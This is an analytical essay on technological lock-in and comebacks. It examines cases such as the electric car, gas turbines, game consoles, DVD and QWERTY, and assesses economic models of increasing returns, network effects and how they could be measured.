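A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and uses the hot gas to turn a shaft. Steam turbines already dominated electricity generation when the Swiss town of Neuchâtel installed an early gas turbine for power in 1939. It turned less than a fifth of the fuel's energy into electricity, considerably less than the best steam plants did. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff cite Jorge Islas's 1997 study of how the gas turbine got round this lock-in as evidence that lock-in need not be permanent. They also conclude from it that the skills behind a losing technology may be worth preserving because someone can develop them in a different setting.

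Gas turbines improved in a different setting, aviation. Jet engines are gas turbines, and low weight matters so much in an aircraft that air forces would pay for an engine that burned a lot of fuel. Military budgets and airlines thus financed decades of improvement in materials and design. Meanwhile, power companies bought gas turbines to run during the few hours a year when demand peaks. For a plant that runs so rarely, low construction cost and a quick start matter more than fuel consumption.

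The gas turbine then gained a great deal by joining forces with its rival. Its exhaust is hot enough to raise steam, which can drive a steam turbine. If the gas turbine converts 38 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity and the steam turbine converts 35 per cent of the remaining 62, the plant as a whole reaches

0.38 + 0.62 × 0.35 ≈ 0.60

Combined-cycle plants, which pair a gas turbine with a steam turbine, are much more efficient than either machine alone. They became a standard choice for new gas-fired power stations in the 1990s, after the United States and Europe lifted restrictions on burning gas to make electricity.

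The incumbent had no network advantage among electricity users, because both machines supply the same power to the same grid. Its advantage was in experience and efficiency, which outside investment could overcome. The case therefore supports the argument about improving in another industry, but it offers little evidence about markets where buyers follow one another. It is also not quite a reversal, because a combined-cycle plant contains a steam turbine.

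### Game consoles

A console's network advantage lies mostly in its games, because studios write for consoles that many people own. The market leader has still changed several times. Sega did well with its 16-bit Genesis, but Sony's PlayStation took the lead in the next generation. Sega had stopped making consoles by the time Microsoft launched the Xbox in 2001.

Sega's next machine, the 32-bit Saturn, could not play Genesis games. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff present this as a model for firms that have lost a race, yet they also describe Sega as the dominant player at the time. A dominant firm gives up an advantage when it makes its new product incompatible with its old one. The Saturn had to attract studios and buyers from scratch, as the PlayStation did, and it lost.

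When Microsoft challenged Sony, by contrast, it brought Sega's successful game titles to the Xbox and tried to benefit from the popularity of its own operating system, according to Dolfsma and Leydesdorff. Acquiring part of a network this way, instead of building one, makes more sense for a latecomer than abandoning whatever network it has.

Their other example is a browser company that gave its product away after losing to Microsoft's Internet Explorer. They call it Yahoo, but it was Netscape. Giving a product away is better understood as a price cut, which makes the product more attractive without reducing the value of its existing users.

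When consoles can't play the previous generation's games, each generation starts a new race in which no firm has an installed base. Suppose the firms are equally good and equally likely to win each race. With two firms, the previous leader loses half the time, and with three it loses two-thirds of the time. We would therefore expect frequent changes of leader even if lock-in within each generation were complete. In these changes, one firm overtakes another with a new console, and no locked-out console has come back.

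### VHS and DVD

VHS, the video cassette format of JVC and Matsushita, beat Sony's Betamax and Philips's V2000 and dominated from the early 1980s until well into the 1990s. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff say the losing formats were technically better. The DVD then replaced VHS. They explain that the DVD first gained share for other reasons, such as its capacity for storing data, which gave it a much larger market than video alone. Once enough people had it, the video market switched to it as well.

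The use of discs for data storage may have helped lower the cost of the discs and their drives, much as phones did for batteries. But VHS was also easier to displace than it looked. A DVD player worked with the same television, and a household could keep its old recorder and tapes, so buyers lost little by adding the new format. Rental shops could stock both. The owners of VHS, JVC and Matsushita, offered little resistance because they joined Sony and Philips in backing the DVD.

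Sony and Philips came back with a different technology, the DVD, but this did not help Betamax. The DVD had never lost to VHS, so its success shows that a new product can end a lock-in but leaves open whether one that lost earlier can.

### Comeback or replacement?

In a true comeback, a technology competes and loses, and the same technology later wins buyers from the one that beat it. Only the electric car comes close to meeting this definition.

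| Case | Had it lost an earlier race? | Did the same technology return? | What kind of change was it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric car | Yes, by about 1920 | The car did, with a different battery | Comeback, still incomplete |
| Gas turbine | It struggled against an established rival | Yes, much improved | Late entry, then combination with the rival |
| Game consoles | Some makers had | No | New race in each generation |
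| DVD | No | It was new | Replacement |

Even the electric car is a disputable example of a comeback. Its modern battery owes little to the lead-acid cells of 1900, and most of today's manufacturers have no connection with the early ones, so it could reasonably be called a new technology with an old name. The distinction matters because new technologies replace old ones fairly often, while a losing technology that recovers after a century would be strong evidence against permanent lock-in. The best argument for calling it a comeback is that the design, a car with an electric motor and a rechargeable battery, is the same and lost mainly because of the battery and the electricity supply, which both later improved outside the car industry.

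### What a handful of successes can't tell us

Researchers chose these cases because a change occurred, so the cases cannot show how often locked-out technologies recover, and can't easily show what causes recovery. Suppose 100 technologies were locked out, five came back, and four of those five had first survived in a niche. Anyone who studied only those five would conclude that niches are very important. But if 76 of the 95 failures had also survived in a niche, the chance of a comeback would be one in twenty with a niche (4 out of 80) or without one (1 out of 20).

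Failures in the car market are a more useful comparison for the electric car. The steam car lost to the petrol car at about the same time as the electric car, and it faced the same filling stations and mass-produced competitors, but it never returned. Unlike the electric car, it had no large outside market that kept improving its technology, and it couldn't count as a zero-emission car if it burned fuel. Hydrogen fuel-cell cars, which never had a market to lose, do count towards zero-emission targets in Britain and South Korea, yet they have found few buyers. No industry comparable to phones and laptops has made their most expensive part cheap. Three technologies are too few to prove anything, but they suggest that regulation alone would not have brought the electric car back.

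Broader samples also have limits. Fisher and Pry's 17 substitutions include only those that had already begun. Windrum and Birchenhall cite long-run studies of energy, shipping and urban transport by Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, in which new technologies displace dominant ones, though infrequently. Following whole sectors is better than picking famous cases, but such records contain little about challengers that never gained a noticeable share. Foreman-Peck's 1,380 carmakers and Taalbi and Nielsen's 36,000 models include losers as well as winners, but all of them come from a single adoption race.

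A proper estimate would need a list of locked-out technologies, drawn up before anyone knew which would recover and then tracked for a long time. Dijk and colleagues (2016) reviewed the evidence on battery cars and judged their niche insufficient to displace the petrol car. Nine years later, one new car in four was electric, counting plug-in hybrids. A survey that ended in 2016 would have recorded the electric car as a technology that lost and did not come back.

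## How far the models apply to real markets

Arthur's model does not seem to fit the car market, where petrol's network advantage probably stopped growing long ago. Permanent lock-in depends on several assumptions, any of which may fail in a real market. Each extra user must add as much value as the last, buyers' tastes must not differ too widely, and each buyer must choose only one technology. The market must also start empty, an assumption Witt objected to. Finally, old machines must never leave the count, because otherwise the entrenched technology's advantage has a ceiling.

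### If extra users add less and less

When the benefits of learning run out, the lead a technology needs to lock in the market can grow as the market does. Lock-in then remains certain, as Arthur noted in 1983, only if the required lead stays within the largest leads that chance keeps producing in an even race. By the law of the iterated logarithm, those leads are about 210 units after 10,000 sales and 2,300 after a million.

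A market can avoid lock-in even if the benefits of adding users never run out. If every doubling of a technology's users adds 0.6 to its value, an S buyer who prefers B by 0.6 gives it up only when A has more than twice as many users. A's lead must therefore always exceed a third of all sales before S buyers switch. If ten people already own each technology, the calculated chance that either ever locks in is under 2 per cent.

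This change would also have reversed the result of the simulated breakthrough. At the earliest point when B could improve, A had twice as many users as B, so A's lead would have been worth only 0.6. Leaving aside user numbers, R buyers valued the improved B 1.92 more than A, and S buyers valued it far more, so everyone would have switched at once. The breakthrough would have worked at any time until A had about nine times as many users as B.

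### If buyers differ enough

Bassanini and Dosi (1999), in *Competing Technologies, Technological Monopolies and the Rate of Convergence*, prove that unlimited increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for a monopoly. The outcome depends on how strong those returns are compared with the differences between buyers. In their 2006 version, quoted by Cantner and Vannuccini, they add that Arthur's result requires fairly similar buyers and returns that increase linearly.

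A simple case shows how the comparison works. Let a technology's value rise by c times the natural logarithm of its number of users, and let tastes follow a bell-shaped (logistic) curve whose width is s. The odds that the next buyer chooses A are then

(nA/nB)^(c/s)

If A has four users for every one of B's, or 80 per cent of the market, the formula gives:

| Network effect relative to spread of tastes (c/s) | Chance that the next buyer chooses A | A's share from then on |
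|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | Falls towards one half |
| 1 | 80% | Stays the same on average |
| 2 | 94% | Rises towards the whole market |

In the first row, B is never locked out, and any improvement increases its sales. In the last row, B is being locked out, but an improvement worth more than about 1.4 times s would turn the market towards it.

Stable sharing is nevertheless rare in markets with network effects. Bassanini and Dosi (1998) argue in *Competing Technologies, International Diffusion and the Rate of Convergence* that a market can approach a monopoly faster than it approaches any lasting division, so conditions usually change before a division settles. Dominant products would therefore be common even if the models allowed sharing, so their number is weak evidence that returns rise without limit. Bassanini and Dosi also argue that whether buyers gain more from users at home or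 abroad explains why French-style AZERTY keyboards survive beside QWERTY ones while a single video format won everywhere.

### When increasing returns leave no room for history

Page's *Path Dependence* (2006) questions the common view that increasing returns cause path dependence. If everyone prefers A at the start and both technologies gain equally from each sale, A wins whatever order the buyers arrive in, so history has no influence even though returns are increasing. As Cantner and Vannuccini summarise the argument, path dependence comes from the harm that choosing one option does to the others. In Arthur's market each buyer takes a single machine, so B loses a sale every time A makes one.

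Buyers can sometimes use both the old technology and the new one instead of choosing between them. Households kept their video recorders when they bought DVD players, and most devices that use IPv6 also use IPv4. In such markets, a new technology has to be worth adding, which is easier than being worth switching to.

Page also distinguishes processes that depend on the order of past events from "phat"-dependent ones, which depend only on the totals. A buyer in Arthur's model looks only at how many people have bought A and B, so two markets with the same totals have the same prospects. The order in which R and S buyers arrive matters only because it determines the totals. To judge whether B can recover, we need to know A's present lead but not how A got it.

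### Motor ships and steamships

Economists have mostly studied what these models predict for the very long run, which no data can show. Dosi, Moneta and Stepanova (2017), in *Dynamic Increasing Returns and Innovation Diffusion*, instead tried to match one to market shares over a few decades. They studied how motor ships, which usually have diesel engines, replaced steamships in Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Spain. Steam dominated merchant shipping in 1925, although a magazine reported that year that a motor ship burned 15 tons of fuel a day, compared with 30 for an oil-burning steamer, and could carry 20 per cent more cargo.

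The model is an urn in which each ball is a ship. Its rule can be interpreted as a buyer asking an odd number of owners which type they have and copying the majority. If each buyer asks three owners, a type that 60 per cent of owners have wins about 65 per cent of new orders. Each year the simulation scraps a thirtieth of the original fleet and adds enough new ships to match the country's actual total. New orders start evenly split between motor and steam.

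Dosi and colleagues ran 80 simulations for each country. Motor ships won in half of them, and the researchers compared only those runs with the historical record. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the simulated shares and another to the real ones, and found no significant difference between the two curves in any country.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems. A model in which steam wins half the time does not explain why motor ships won in all five countries, which would happen once in 32 times if each outcome were an independent coin toss. The countries probably influenced one another, but fuel savings are a more obvious explanation, and the model does not include them. The simulation also starts from an even split, so it leaves out the advantage of steam's huge existing fleet, which a latecomer has to overcome.

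The makeup of a shipping fleet can also change slowly after buyers' preferences have changed. If owners keep a fleet the same size, replace a thirtieth of its ships each year and order only motor ships, the share of motor ships takes seven and a half years to rise from 25 to 50 per cent. The same rise took eight years in Finland and 18 in Norway.

### Why an S-shaped curve proves little

The simulated reversals only loosely resemble Fisher and Pry's substitutions, in which the ratio of new to old technology doubles at regular intervals. Even a perfect match would not confirm the model, because markets without network effects can produce the same curve.

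Suppose people adopt B after meeting someone who uses it. If x is B's share, the rate of new adoptions is proportional to x(1 − x), because each adoption requires a meeting between someone who has B and someone who doesn't. This gives the Fisher–Pry curve.

The replicator model also produces an S-shaped adoption curve, even though its buyers gain nothing from other people using the same technology. If B's merit exceeds A's by a constant amount g, B's share x grows at the rate v·g·x(1 − x), where v is the speed at which buyers respond.

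Buyers who ignore one another can also produce the curve. If their tastes follow the same bell-shaped distribution as before and B improves by 0.7 times s every year, the ratio of people who prefer B to people who prefer A doubles each year, without imitation, network effects or a breakthrough.

Dosi and colleagues note that rival theories of diffusion disagree about how much adopters differ, how rational they are and what they gain from one another's choices. Teixeira and Leite (2012), in *Innovation Diffusion with Heterogeneous Networked Agents*, observe that S-shaped curves fit the spread of many innovations well but reveal little about how that spread happens. A better test would hold quality and price fixed and check whether sales respond to the number of other users, as the study of Norway's first car chargers tried to do for charging networks.

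### Four contests between standards

Papachristos and van de Kaa (2020), in *A System Dynamics Model of Standards Competition*, include many more influences than Arthur did, including reputation, marketing, compatibility and supporters' commitment. They applied the same model to four contests that other researchers had described, and scored each side on the factors those researchers had considered important. They simulated each contest 100 times, and in all four the real winner came out ahead on average.

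| Contest, with the winner first | Scores that favoured the winner | Scores that favoured the loser | A change that could have reversed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| USB and FireWire (computer connections) | 2 | 2 | Twice as many complementary products for FireWire at first |
| Wi-Fi and HomeRF (wireless networks) | 5 | 0 | 50% more revenue for HomeRF |
| AC-3 and MPEG (digital sound) | 6 | 2 | 30% more revenue for MPEG |
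| Blu-ray and HD DVD (video discs) | 2 | 0 | Three times more investment in HD DVD, relative to Blu-ray |

The count leaves out two factors that changed over time, the standards' flexibility and the diversity of their supporters.

Wi-Fi and Blu-ray were ahead on every score in the count, so almost any sensible model would have picked them. The scores also came from case studies written after the winners were known. If a researcher attributes a victory to the winner's commitment and then gives the winner a high score for commitment, the simulation shows that the explanation is consistent but cannot show that the explanation is true. Papachristos and van de Kaa say that the results are not estimates of real market shares and that they had little share data to check them against. For the sound formats, they used the number of licensed manufacturers in 2017, which was 1,490 for AC-3 and 1,066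 for MPEG.

USB and FireWire are the most informative pair. FireWire entered the market six years before USB and started with more technical know-how. In the simulations, that early start could have cancelled out USB's other advantages if USB's supporters had been less committed. But FireWire never had more than a third of the PC market, so it wasn't locked in, and USB only overcame a head start. AC-3 came closer to overturning an incumbent, because MPEG had users from an earlier generation and AC-3 had none.

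A technology can also lose its head start because buyers expect little of it. Fontana (2008), in *Competing technologies and market dominance*, studies how Fast Ethernet became the dominant standard for faster office networks without a clear early lead. Buyers consistently had low expectations of the early technology, and new groups of buyers with particular uses then strengthened its rival. In Arthur's model, buyers have no expectations and the mix of buyer types is fixed, so neither could happen.

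### QWERTY and Dvorak

The Dvorak keyboard is the best-known candidate for a better technology that lock-in kept out. In 1873 Christopher Sholes found that alphabetical keys jammed on an early typewriter, so he rearranged them to make the typebars for most words come up from different directions. The machine's design soon went out of use, but its QWERTY layout stayed.

Paul David argued in 1985 that QWERTY became entrenched because of how people learned to type. Schools and manuals first taught eight-finger touch typing on QWERTY. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, which gave more people a reason to learn the same layout. David argued that this feedback kept out the Dvorak layout of the 1930s, even though experiments had found it more efficient. Arthur's 1983 paper mentions a report that Dvorak was 35 per cent faster.

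Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged that evidence in 1990. As Puffert recounts, they showed that the experiments behind the most dramatic claims were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. The experiments they trusted implied that retraining typists would never recover its cost. Donald Norman, a leading authority on ergonomics, estimated Dvorak's advantage at about 10 per cent.

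Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how long it takes as well as how much speed it adds. A typist who types for 1,000 hours a year and loses 100 hours to retraining would recover that time in under five months if Dvorak is 35 per cent faster, in 13 months if it is 10 per cent faster and in five years if it is 2 per cent faster. For someone who types for only 200 hours a year, recovering the time would take five and a half years even with the 10 per cent gain.

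Their evidence on speed is stronger than their account of how QWERTY won. They pointed out that typists on other keyboards had also won contests and that makers competed hard on features. They also suggested that suppliers could have trained typists on any layout. Puffert notes that they gave no evidence that suppliers did so while QWERTY was taking over, and did not answer David's point about independent schools.

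Neil Kay argued in 2013 that QWERTY was the better solution from the start and would win every time if we could rerun history. This is a serious objection to the idea that QWERTY won by chance, but it leaves open whether the market could later abandon QWERTY. In 1983, Arthur had already allowed for cases in which buyers adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, the conditions change, and by then users and equipment have adapted to it. In the model's terms, a long line of R buyers gives A its lead, and every later buyer is an S buyer who would prefer B. QWERTY could have been the right layout for typewriters with typebars that jammed, but a poor one for machines without typebars.

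The keyboard is a weak test of lock-in because Dvorak's advantage over QWERTY is probably small. Computer users can now change the layout in their settings, so finding a compatible machine is much less of a problem than it was. Few have switched to Dvorak, probably because of habit, the effort of relearning and the modest gain.

Betamax is a weak example too. Liebowitz and Margolis presented substantial evidence that it was not the better format for consumers. Its early cassettes were too short for a full American football game, and many buyers cared more about playing time than Sony had expected.

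### Which mistakes count as market failures

Shalizi (1995), in *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, describes when staying with QWERTY would be a market failure. Everyone would have to be better off after a joint switch, even counting the cost of switching, while anyone who switched alone would lose. Liebowitz and Margolis set a similar test in 1995 by dividing path dependence into three degrees:

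| Degree | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Early events decided the outcome, but did no harm | Driving on the left or the right |
| Second | The outcome proved worse than another, but nobody could have known or affordably avoided it | Countries left with several railway gauges |
| Third | People could have avoided or corrected the worse outcome at a cost below the gain, and did not | Perhaps Britain's small coal wagons |

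Liebowitz and Margolis count the adoption of a worse technology as a market failure only in third-degree cases, where the loss could have been prevented. They think such cases are very unlikely, because if people can foresee that a technology will be better, its owner can sell it cheaply at first and recover the money later.

Their opponents reply that this test misses the point. David called the idea of third-degree path dependence incoherent, and Puffert argues that history matters because people usually lack the foresight to avoid the worse outcome. If the original choice was reasonable, the market has not failed, but B may still face A's full lead when it improves.

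Britain's coal wagons are the strongest evidence that a market can keep a much worse technology. Small wagons with outdated brakes and lubrication stayed in use until the mid-twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger modern ones would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent and given society a return of about 24 per cent. Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons as useful for small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users benefited from them.

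Collieries and other private owners held most of the wagons, and the law made railways carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. A railway would also have saved little until it had replaced a large proportion of the wagons. Change came quickly after the government nationalised the railways and the mines. Whether this was a third-degree error depends on what it would have cost to change the law earlier, which Scott did not estimate.

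Farmers face a similar problem on a smaller scale. Some control pests with predatory insects, but pesticide drifting from a neighbour's field kills them, so the method works only if everyone nearby adopts it. Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby found that the cost of persuading a large group often prevents farmers from switching together. New pests and resistance to pesticides have sometimes broken the lock-in to pesticides. The losing method can therefore recover without improving if the incumbent gets worse.

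### Can buyers and firms solve the problem themselves?

Spulber (2008) argues in *Unlocking Technology* that lock-in is rare because markets have several ways to avoid it. A few buyers can agree on a technology among themselves, and firms can coordinate large numbers of buyers through prices and marketing. Firms also have reasons to make their products compatible when that is efficient, so buyers can benefit from a large network without all choosing the same technology. Spulber thinks significant network effects occur only in information technology, communications and some electronics, where firms are used to solving these problems.

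In one example, a European competition case against Microsoft, the European Commission predicted that Microsoft's Media Player would dominate its market, but Adobe's Flash Player and Apple's iTunes grew instead. Regulators can mistake a lead for lock-in. Spulber also cites the steady flow of new products as evidence against lock-in, but that evidence leaves out any products that lock-in kept off the market.

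The problem also occurs outside electronics, as with wagons, pest control and railway gauges. North America had six widely used gauges by the 1870s, but its railways coordinated on a common one fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew, partly by cooperating and partly by merging into larger systems. This supports Spulber's argument. Spain, however, kept its own gauge, and converting it would cost an estimated $5 billion. Large networks had grown up there before the value of a common gauge became clear.

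A firm does not always gain by making its product work with others, because an incumbent may lose customers to a rival whose users can then reach the incumbent's network. Coordination can also be slow even when converters exist, as the spread of IPv6 shows.

### What it would take to measure a real market

To use the condition G > c·d on a real market, we would have to measure how much better B is (G), how much each extra user is worth (c) and how many users count towards A's lead (d). None of these appears in ordinary sales figures.

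The value of an extra user is hard to separate from quality, because good products attract more buyers. A direct approach is to find out how much more people will pay for A than for an equally good B. Suppose the answer is $100 when A has 2 million users and B has 1 million. We still need to know how this premium changes with the size of the lead. Calculated from that one observation, the gap B would need is:

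| Users of A and B | If every extra user adds the same amount | If every doubling adds the same amount | If only market share matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million and 1 million | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 9 million and 1 million | $800 | $317 | $240 |
| 99 million and 1 million | $9,800 | $663 | $294 |

A breakthrough worth $350 would overcome a nine-to-one lead in the last two columns but not in the first. Researchers would therefore need to observe the premium at several market sizes to forecast a reversal.

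Sales to date also overstate the lead, because some machines are no longer in use and converters make others reachable. If each user counts equally, the effective lead is

(1 − cB)·nA − (1 − cA)·nB

where nA and nB now include only active users, and cB and cA are again the shares of the other network that a converter opens to users of B and of A. Suppose A has sold 9 million units, of which 6 million are still in use, and a converter gives B's users access to 80 per cent of them. B has 1 million users, whom A's users can't reach. A's lead is then 200,000 instead of 8 million. At $100 per million users, it is worth $20 instead of $800. If buyers deal mainly with people in their own country or trade, only those users should count. Buyers who look ahead will also use the lead they expect, which may differ from the present one.

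The performance gap has to exclude benefits that come from other users, such as a wider choice of accessories and repair shops. It should include the difference in price and, for people who already own A, the cost of switching. The average gap can also mislead when buyers value B differently. Suppose half of buyers think B is worth $400 more than A, the other half think it is worth $50 more, and A's lead is worth $200. The average gap of $225 is larger than the lead, but only half of buyers would choose B. Even a single measure of performance can be very uncertain. The Dvorak estimates run from 2 to 35 per cent, and typing speed is much easier to test than the value of a car or a computer system.
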